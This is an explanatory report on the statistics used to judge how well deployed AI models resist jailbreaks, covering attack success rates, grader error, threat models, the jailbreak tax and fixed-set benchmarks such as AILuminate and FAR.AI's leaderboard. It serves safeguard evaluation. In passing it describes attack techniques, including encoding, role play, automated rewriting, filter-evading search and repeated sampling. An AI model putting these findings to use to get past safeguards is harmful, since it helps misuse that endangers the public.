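# Statistics for judging how well deployed AI models resist jailbreaks

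## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the decision the figures must support

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers requests written in ordinary language. The most capable models can help with work in chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of that help would be as useful to an attacker as to a scientist. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some users look for jailbreaks, or bypasses, which are ways of prompting the model that get past the safeguards.

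Developers, government bodies and independent testers now publish figures on how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, and release decisions depend on those figures. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, Meta commits to defining, implementing and validating safeguards before it deploys a model that would substantially contribute to a listed threat scenario. Governments take such decisions too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how US export controls, imposed after a report of a bypass, led the company to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 for all users in June 2026. Whoever makes the decision, whether in a ministry or on a company's board, acts as a regulator and has to judge whether the figures justify a release.

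### The layers around a deployed model

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines requests that could contribute to serious harm. The refusal therefore comes from the same model that would otherwise have written the answer.

A filter, or classifier, is an AI system that is separate from the main model and usually smaller. An input filter checks each request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer, often together with the request, before the user sees it. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some services use a monitor to check that reasoning. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists such monitors as a standard safeguard, alongside refusal training and filters.

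Account enforcement targets users rather than individual requests. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could do this. The developer responds to repeated suspicious requests with a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under another name. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and updates its models and filters every 24 hours using what it has learned.

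The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts these measures by purpose. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour from the model, access safeguards stop dangerous people from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear. Developers layer safeguards because each one sometimes fails, a practice engineers call defence in depth. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds that the major laboratories have increasingly converged on this approach, and cites OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5, which discusses protections over user inputs, tool use and final outputs.

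A test of the bare model, which measures little besides refusal training, therefore differs from a test of the whole service. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners. A single robustness figure for "the model" could not describe both products. Testers also need to record which model answered. When a Fable 5 filter blocks a request, the service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a tester who saves only the text of the reply may grade Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's.

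Testing the bare model can understate or overstate how well the deployed service is protected. It leaves out filters and bans, which tends to understate the protection, but it also leaves out the web pages and tools that a finished service connects to the model, through which hostile text can arrive. A good result on one route into the service also does not carry over to the others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, warns that interfaces without certain safeguard components may bring additional vulnerabilities. It adds that where a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the other layers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research institute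 GovAI, asks developers to report on each major deployment configuration rather than once per model. It also observes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

Account bans and filters are hard to test together, because testers who keep getting banned spend their time opening accounts and learn little about the filters. Clymer and colleagues propose testing them separately. In the main test nobody is banned, but testers are told when they would have been, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, which sets the size of the penalty. For example, if a tester needs 10 hours to succeed and would have lost three accounts, and a new account takes 5 hours to open, the adjusted figure is 25 hours. Of these, 15 depend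 on the estimate of how long it takes to replace an account, which a reader can't tell from the total alone.

### The vocabulary of a jailbreak test

Suppose a bookshop runs an AI assistant that must never reveal how a detective novel ends. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name. Another customer gets the name by using a jailbreak, which here is a different wording of the question that leads the assistant to break its rule.

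A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that unlocks most of the forbidden requests in a domain. It is a bigger problem than a jailbreak that works for only one request, because a serious misuse project needs many answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads a team that has tested safeguards with most of the leading laboratories, likens it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single toxic remark.

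Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how many requests it must work on. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of the five domains they test. Clymer and colleagues require it to take any question and return the same response that unrestricted access would give. A wording that reveals 80 endings out of 100 is universal by the FAR.AI rule but not by the stricter one. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it states the threshold.

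The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a grader, either a person or a program, judges that the attack succeeded. If the bookshop's tester asks about 100 novels and the grader finds that the assistant gave away 12 endings, the ASR is 12%. The figure needs a counting rule because a tester can try the same request more than once. Suppose the tester made ten attempts at each novel, 1,000 in all, and 30 succeeded, spread over the same 12 novels. Then 12% of the requests succeeded but only 3% of the attempts did, and both figures are correct.

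Testers can use a fixed set of attacks or an adaptive attacker. A fixed, or static, set is written in advance and stays the same whatever the assistant replies. An adaptive attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next prompt. Timm and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attacker uses feedback, so a program that rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's response still produces a static attack. Static attacks can also be skilful. In their own tests, experts put together attacks that did far better than random combinations, without tuning them to any particular model.

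A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. One threat model for the bookshop is a customer with a free evening and no technical training who wants to know the ending of one book. Another is a rival firm with a paid programmer and a month to spare that wants the ending of every book in stock. The same safeguard may stop the customer but not the firm.

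Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this idea precise. They write a threat model as a triple (s, D, C). Here s is the true criterion of success, D is the distribution of harmful requests that matter, and C stands for the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. Together with a rule for combining repeated attempts, the triple defines an attack success probability, α. In the simplest case, with one attempt at each request, α is the chance that an attack made under conditions C, on a request drawn from D, satisfies s. Nobody observes α directly. A test produces an estimate of it,

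ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n,

where each J is 1 if the grader marks that request as a success and 0 if not. The grader's verdict J stands in for the criterion s, and the n requests in the test stand in for D. Without the triple, the ASR is still a correct count of what happened in the test, but there is no defined quantity outside the test for it to estimate.

### The claim that an approval rests on

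No developer is in a position to promise that nobody will get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and Anthropic itself considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust. What a developer can defend is a claim about a particular attacker:

> An attacker with a given **skill** and a given **budget** is unlikely to obtain a given **kind of help** within a given **period**.

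Clymer and colleagues show what it takes to fill the sentence's four blanks. They wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, and they had to define each term before they could begin the argument. The table compares their definitions with a typical headline, "2% of attacks succeeded".

| Blank | As Clymer and colleagues fill it | What "2% of attacks succeeded" leaves open |
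|---|---|---|
| Skill | A novice with little or no experience in the field | Whether amateurs, experts or a program wrote the attacks |
| Budget | Less than $30,000 | What the attacks cost, and what more money would have bought |
| Kind of help | Answers to requests that represent one pathway to large-scale harm, scored from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's answer) | Which requests the testers used, and how useful an answer had to be |
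| Period | A misuse attempt that lasts more than two weeks | Whether the testers worked for an hour or a month |

Two services could both report a 2% jailbreak success rate after very different tests. One used a program that sent each of a thousand old prompts once. The other paid specialists to attack its model for a month, and they adjusted their approach daily. The second result is far stronger evidence of resistance, but the percentage alone doesn't show how the model was tested.

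The period can mean either the attacker's working time or how long the approval remains good as new jailbreaks circulate and more people try them. Clymer and colleagues record the hours that testers spend evading the safeguards and separately forecast the risk one month ahead, using a month as a stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice a problem and correct it. A developer that reports "no bypass in 40 hours" has addressed only the attacker's working time.

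"Unlikely" also needs a numerical threshold, and the right one depends on the number of attackers. If 100 attackers try independently, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an attacker who publishes a working jailbreak raises the others' chances. Clymer and colleagues set a ceiling on expected large-scale harm instead of using the word "unlikely". A ceiling is more useful to a regulator, but it requires estimates of how many people would try and how long they would persist, which a jailbreak test doesn't provide.

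The regulator should insist that the developer state, before the test begins, what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what assumptions it is making. The UK AI Security Institute puts this step first in its recommended process. A developer that chooses the attacker after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the safeguards withstood.

Even a fully specified figure is only one piece of evidence among several. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes how much weight a single test result can carry from whether all the evidence together justifies deployment. (A red team is a group commissioned to attack a system to find its weaknesses.) Test results are also less closely tied to actual risk than published figures tend to suggest. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red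 teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Two ways to decide wrongly

If a regulator approves a weak safeguard, the harm falls mainly on the victims of misuse, who had no part in the decision and usually no dealings with the developer. Much of this harm is irreversible, since withdrawing a model does not take back instructions that someone has already copied. The developer loses reputation and pays for repairs. Other developers may suffer as well. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

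A regulator can also reject a sound safeguard. The developer then loses revenue, and users lose a tool. Those users include the security staff and biologists whose legitimate work most resembles misuse. The gain in safety may also be small. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker stopped by one model can try others, so keeping a well-defended model off the market does little good while a poorly defended one of similar ability remains available.

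How strong must the evidence be? Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the safeguard is weak. Let A be the cost of approving a weak safeguard and R the cost of rejecting a sound one. Approval has the lower expected cost when p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, which is the same as

p < R / (A + R).

If the harm from a wrong approval, A, is 99 times the harm from a wrong rejection, R, the regulator should approve only when p is below 1%. If A is four times R, the threshold rises to 20%. The same test report can therefore justify releasing one model and not another. Nobody knows A or R precisely. Because the two harms fall on different people, weighing them is also partly a political judgement, which jailbreak statistics cannot settle.

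There are sometimes options between a full release and none. A regulator might find the evidence sufficient for a version limited to vetted users but not for a public one. The GovAI report recommends such trusted-access programmes for researchers, with extra oversight where the developer relaxes the restrictions. Developers can also tighten the filters, which lowers the risk of a wrong approval but inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a later update made them flag innocent coding and debugging work more often.

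A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on a test containing only harmful requests, so the test must also include harmless ones. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of safeguards against national-security misuse, describes the ideal safeguard as one that restricts adversaries without compromising the model's usefulness. The GovAI report recommends that developers publish the rate at which their safeguards wrongly block benign prompts.

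## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on choices testers make before sending the first prompt: which requests to use, how many tries each request gets, and what an answer must contain to count as a success. Changing any of these changes the underlying quantity that the ASR estimates, which Chouldechova and colleagues call α, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

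### Comparing two rates

As a parallel, suppose that 65% of patients in a medical trial survive on a new drug, against 40% on the standard treatment. These figures support the claim that the drug will work better for future patients only if the researchers measured both groups in the same way. If they counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the standard treatment, enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison.

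Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The quantities the ASRs are meant to measure must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). A precise definition may still not be sensible. For example, a tester could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but learn nothing about safety.

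Confidence intervals measure only the chance variation from testing a limited number of requests, so they do not reveal either kind of failure. If the measurement is biased, testing more requests narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Attack success rates (ASRs) are often not comparable between domains, because test authors rarely try to make the requests equally difficult. If a developer reports an ASR of 5% in chemistry and 15% in computer security, the chemistry safeguards may be stronger, or the test may have used harder requests in chemistry. The comparison does make sense when both sets of requests are samples of the harmful requests that real users send, because the two rates then describe how often attacks succeed in actual use.

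### How many tries each request gets

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p)ᴷ, and therefore

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
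|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a real case. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 0.89 for their attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established rival method, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at how each figure was produced. Huang and colleagues drew 8 answers from the model under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the grader. The rival method got one answer per request.

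With 392 tries, any request that has at least a 1% chance of success per try has at least a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the scoring program gave only modestly lower rates than counting a request as broken whenever any answer succeeded, so it does not change this much. The figures 0.89 and 0.31 therefore do not show which method is better. A fairer test would have given the other method 392 tries too, which was feasible because it produces 500 candidate prompts for each request as it runs.

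They then repeated the experiment, drawing 49 answers per request under each setting. The one-try ASR stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the at-least-once ASR rose as the settings made the model's answers more random, because it depends on how success is spread over the requests. If every request has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who tries each one 49 times will succeed on practically all of them. The one-try ASR is also 20% if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, but then the attacker still succeeds on only a fifth after 49 tries. More randomness moved Llama 2 towards the first case. The chance of success fell for many requests, but fewer had a chance of practically zero.

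Repeating an unmodified request many times can work almost as well as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a request as broken if any of about 50 tries succeeded. For their baseline, they tried each request only once without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu's study, and measured an ASR of 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how current services would fare. A fair comparison needs to give the baseline as many tries as the attack.

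Studies can use the same label for different counting rules. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" to mean that at least one variant of the attack succeeds on a given request. Yu and colleagues (2024) use it to mean the success rate of the single best variant over all requests. If ten variants each break a different tenth of the requests, the ASR is 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second. Only the second helps show whether the attacker has a universal jailbreak. If testers picked the best variant on the same requests they used to score it, some of its success is luck, and the rate will probably fall on new requests.

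The right rule for an approval decision depends on the attacker in the threat model. An attacker who can recognise a good answer can keep trying until they get one, so the at-least-once rate applies, up to the number of tries that account bans allow. A novice who cannot tell a working procedure from a plausible but wrong one gains much less from having 392 answers to choose from.

A regulator can avoid choosing in advance by asking for the number of tries and successes for each request, since either rate can be computed from those counts. The counts can't be recovered from a single percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues often found that ASR definitions were ambiguous and the code for computing ASR was missing, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs lacked enough detail.

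### Whether the requests are really harmful

An ASR is also meaningful only if the requests are ones a model should refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate 16 categories of rules drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested had ASRs between 31% and 52% overall, and between 80% and 94% in a few categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were extremely unsafe or the requests were flawed.

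Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were allowed under any reasonable reading of the policies. Under adult content, one request was for tips on using adult dating apps and another was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. They checked the ten requests under political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two would clearly have been acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. Many began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer yes without writing any campaign material. Chu and colleagues had nevertheless reported that, despite OpenAI's explicit ban, jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

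Harmless requests in a test set make a service look less safe than it is. They can also make a bad change look like an improvement, since a developer could lower its ASR by training the model to refuse questions about dating apps. A regulator can easily detect the problem by asking for the ASR without any jailbreak. If that figure is high, reading a few dozen of the requests will usually show whether the model or the test is at fault.

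Even specialists find some requests hard to classify. Timm and colleagues had two experts rate each of their more technical requests, and the experts partly disagreed on those about chemistry and explosives, perhaps because dangerous procedures in those fields overlap with industrial and educational ones.

### When the grader is wrong

Even with sound requests and a clear counting rule, the ASR records the grader's verdicts, and graders make mistakes. Let a be the true success rate. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the grader marks as successes. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Real successes make up a fraction a of the test and failures make up 1 − a, so with one try per request

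expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction works only if the grader is better than chance (TPR > FPR) and its error rates are the same for every response in the test.

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured ASR is 46% on the first and 60% on the second. This happens if the grader catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

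The choice of grader has reversed a published ranking of two models' safety. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used two graders to score the same attack on two Claude models. A rule-based program gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model gave 64% and 36%.

#### An audited grader

Timm and colleagues published an unusually detailed check of the grader behind their leaderboard. A small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each response on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. The response counts as a success only if all three scores reach their thresholds. For the audit, five members of the organisation's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of them again, and the two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's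 kappa of 0.80. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

The grader matched the human judgments on 89% of responses, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks while wrongly flagging only 2.3% of failed attacks. The table gives the rates by domain and applies the correction to a measured ASR of 60%.

| Domain | Failures wrongly flagged | Real jailbreaks missed | True rate implied by a measured 60% |
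|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0% | 33.3% | 90% |
| Chemistry | 7.6% | 19.0% | 71% |
| Computer security | 0% | 11.4% | 68% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | 82% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 77% |
| All domains | 2.3% | 23.6% | 78% |

For all domains together, the TPR is 1 − 0.236 = 0.764, so a measured rate of 60% corrects to (0.60 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 0.78. Timm and colleagues set the threshold for a universal jailbreak at 75%, so a jailbreak that their grader scores at 60% would count as falling short, although its true rate may be above the threshold.

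The effect is largest in biology. If the grader misses a third of real successes there, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average. Yet Timm and colleagues recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, which suggests that the grader misses fewer successes with some techniques than with others. A single miss rate for a whole domain is therefore only a rough guide to how many successes the grader misses with a given technique.

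#### How far to trust the correction

The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate runs from 18.7% to 29.3%, so the corrected figure of 78% could be as low as 73%, just under the threshold, or as high as 84%. In biology, where the miss rate comes from only 60 real jailbreaks, the upper end of the interval gives a corrected rate above 100%. That is impossible, so the assumed error rates do not fit the test.

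The error rates might also be different in an ordinary test because of how the auditors drew their sample. Of the 600 responses, 400 came from the two models with weaker safeguards, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The auditors balanced these 400 between responses that the grader had passed and responses that it had failed, and an ordinary test would have a different balance.

In the audit of 400 responses, about 97% of those the grader marked as successes were real successes, as were about 28% of those it marked as failures. If these proportions, rather than the error rates, carry over to the new test, a measured 60% implies a true rate of 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.28, or about 69%. Both estimates are well above 60%, but they fall on opposite sides of the 75% bar. When a decision depends on the difference, the developer should have people label a random sample of responses from the new test.

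The human labels also contained errors. In a second, blind review, the auditors re-examined the 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label had disagreed, and the miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. Because they did not re-examine the responses on which the two had agreed, the review could only bring the human labels closer to the grader's verdicts, and it could not correct mistakes that both had made.

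Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the errors do not affect comparisons between models. The evidence supports this for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the grader missed similar shares of real jailbreaks (23.0% and 24.7%). The evidence is weaker for the better-defended models. The audit included 100 randomly chosen responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of the 200 was a real jailbreak. This is good evidence that successes were rare in those runs, but it provides no estimate of how often the grader would miss one.

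At the low attack success rates that developers like to report, false positives matter more than misses. The grader flagged two of the 100 GPT-5.5 responses, but the reviewers concluded that neither was a real jailbreak, so the measured 2% included no real successes. When the measured attack success rate is lower than the false positive rate, the correction gives a negative number, which is no evidence that any attack succeeded.

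Repeated tries also multiply false positives. A grader might wrongly flag 2.3% of the answers from a model that never gives harmful help. If the tester makes 50 tries at each request and counts the attack as successful when any answer is flagged, the expected ASR is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or about 69%, provided the grader's errors are independent. In practice a grader tends to make the same mistake on similar answers, so the inflation would be smaller. Someone should still read the flagged answers before an at-least-once rate goes into a report.

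For comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the grader's performance separately for each system and each attack method. The breakdown by attack method matters because some attacks confuse the model into producing rambling or invented text. Common graders tend to mistake this text for compliance, which can inflate the attack success rate (ASR) of those methods.

### Whether the answer is any use

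A response can comply fully with a request and still be wrong. If the bookshop's assistant answers a customer's question but names the wrong murderer, it has broken its rule without revealing the ending. Red-teamers with no specialist training in the subjects labelled the responses for Timm and colleagues. For technical requests, they required enough detail for an expert to check the answer, but no expert did, and the report states that it does not directly assess accuracy.

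A developer can therefore argue that a measured ASR overstates the danger, because getting past the safeguards makes the answer worse. This argument is hard to test directly. Judging instructions for a weapon takes rare expertise, and evaluators need a version of the model that answers freely to compare them with.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by taking questions with known answers and making models refuse them. The questions included 1,000 multiple-choice items on biosecurity and 1,000 grade-school maths problems. For three sizes of Llama 3.1, they instructed the model to refuse the whole topic or, for the two smaller sizes, retrained it to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and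 checked the answers.

Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy.

Jailbroken accuracy includes only questions the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. The baseline for Claude 3.5 Haiku was its accuracy on problems reworded to involve unicorns and magic potions, to account for any mistakes caused by strange wording alone.

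The tax varied widely between attacks. The most damaging attack, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, removed up to 92% of the model's accuracy. On Llama 3.1 70B, which normally solves 94% of the grade-school problems, a tax of 91% leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

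Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack got past refusals and how much it reduced the accuracy of the answers. Ranking attacks by ASR can therefore place a less dangerous attack above a more dangerous one. Suppose a model has a baseline accuracy of 94%. An attack that gets answers to 90% of questions with a tax of 91% produces correct answers to about 8% of all questions, while an attack that gets answers to only 20% with no tax produces correct answers to about 19%.

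"The Jailbreak Tax" also reports that jailbreaking reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B's answers about as much as it did for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. If this held in general, a regulator could assume that jailbreaking makes any model's answers somewhat less accurate.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, to imitate an attacker who tunes the method. All four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the models, although their conclusion removes an argument a developer could have used in its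 own favour.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% of baseline on Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and by 7.7% on Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting. In percentage points, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1. At that setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every question set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so discounting its answers for the damage would have given a regulator little reassurance.

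The two studies may disagree because they chose different attacks. Nikolić and colleagues measured their largest losses on attacks that use a second language model to rewrite the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues included none of these. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and they found that Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Greater ability helps a model decode a message, but it may not help when rewriting has obscured or distorted the question. Nikolić and colleagues did instruct the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, so this can be only part of the explanation. They also compared model sizes within one generation of Llama, whereas the Claude models in Zhu and colleagues' study span several releases.

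For an approval decision, the disagreement about averages matters less than it seems, because attackers can choose their method. Both studies found attacks that barely reduce a model's accuracy. The most worrying one in the newer study is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text that a filter fails to detect. On the three models protected by Anthropic's filters, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the filter and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Some complex codes also got more than half of the prompts through, but they reduced accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever passed the filter, so the 7.7% average comes largely from attacks that would have failed against the deployed service.

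Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, Zhu and colleagues measured an average performance loss of 21.8% on graduate-level science questions that need several steps of reasoning, against 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall. They treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five question sets. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such trend when they moved from grade-school problems to competition mathematics. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 carried out a longer biology task as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. That test used a version of the model without its usual refusals.

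Neither study measured harmful answers directly, and both rely on the assumption that losses on harmless questions carry over to dangerous ones. A developer that wants credit for the damage jailbreaks do to its model's answers should measure that loss on the model itself, using tasks like those in its threat model and jailbreaks that get past its safeguards. Zhu and colleagues advise against any discount without such a test.

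## Reading success rates on fixed attack sets

In a fixed-set test, testers choose a list of harmful requests, wrap each one in attacks prepared beforehand, send the resulting prompts to every model and have a grader mark the replies. Nobody changes an attack after seeing a reply, so every model gets the same prompts, another team can repeat the test, and a computer can run most of it, which keeps it cheap. That suits a regulator who has to treat several developers alike on a small budget. Academic researchers made the format popular in 2024 with HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which paired shared lists of harmful requests with common scoring methods.

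### Comparing results with and without attacks

MLCommons, an industry association that develops benchmarks, published version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe how it works. They send each model 1,200 requests from 12 categories of harm, without any attack. A program then rewrites every request using each of a set of known tactics, such as role play and encoding, and sends the rewritten versions to the same model. One grader marks both rounds. The headline measure is

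Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without attacks − share of safe responses under attack.

Under attack, the average share of safe responses across 39 open-weight models fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. Every model scored worse, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the gap as a direct input to a company's risk assessment, and Goel and colleagues suggest companies set a maximum gap for each category before release.

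A regulator should set the release limit on the share of safe responses under attack, not on the gap between that share and the share without attack alone, because a model that behaves badly without any attack can still have a small gap. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 categories, about 6 points, but also the lowest share of safe responses under attack, 53%. The gap still helps show whether the attacks or the model's ordinary behaviour caused a bad result.

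The benchmark also gives every tactic equal weight. In a test with 20 tactics, one might succeed on 80% of requests and the other 19 on none. The average attack success rate (ASR) would then be 4%, although an attacker who knows the right tactic succeeds 80% of the time. Goel and colleagues saw a milder version of this, with two tactics having a large effect and the weakest almost none. Nearly every tactic also raised the safety score of at least one model, perhaps because the altered prompts confused it. A regulator should therefore ask for the ASR of each tactic.

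Goel and colleagues state that their grade does not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. In validation, their grader wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. MLCommons itself considers the error rates not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

Version 0.7 followed in February 2026. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe flaws in earlier tests, including MLCommons' own. Collections of attacks tend to fill up with well-known styles such as role play, so a developer that has hardened its model against role play looks more robust than it is. Because labels are vague, two organisations can both test "obfuscation" with quite different prompts, and when a score improves from one year to the next, nobody can tell whether the model or the collection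 changed. *Position* (2025), which argues that safety evaluations of language models lack robustness, adds that test sets are often small, repetitive and limited to English.

Maple and colleagues propose sorting attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model rather than by the intended harm, and putting each prompt in exactly one category. Under this scheme, a developer with an overall ASR of 3% would also have to show that its ASR on encoded requests was, say, 30%. The scheme covers only single-message attacks. It also leaves out attacks in other languages and hostile text that arrives through tools.

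MLCommons stresses that version 0.7 is not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues withheld scores because they had not yet measured how reliable the grader is on each kind of attack, and they feared that readers would misinterpret the results. MLCommons published scores for version 0.5, but without the models' names. A regulator deciding about a particular commercial model can therefore use MLCommons' method but won't find a published score for that model.

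### FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026

Timm and colleagues did name the models. They collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request. The others modify a core strategy: 21 are additions such as an invented persona, 17 are transformations such as an encoding, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages.

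These techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, too many to test, so a program drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 with the same even spread, favouring techniques that tend to work but without tuning them to any model.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each. Half were technical requests that two outside experts had reviewed, and half stated their harmful purpose more openly. Each combination had to pass three stages, separately for each model and domain.

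| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The filter saves a lot of money because the first stage takes 1,500 × 40 = 60,000 attacks per model, whereas sending every combination with every request would take 540,000. It also discards few effective attacks, since a combination that succeeds on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. However, the final score slightly overstates how well the attacks work, because 32 of the 72 requests had already been used to select them.

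A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it passes all three stages in at least one domain. The intervals in the table show sampling uncertainty.

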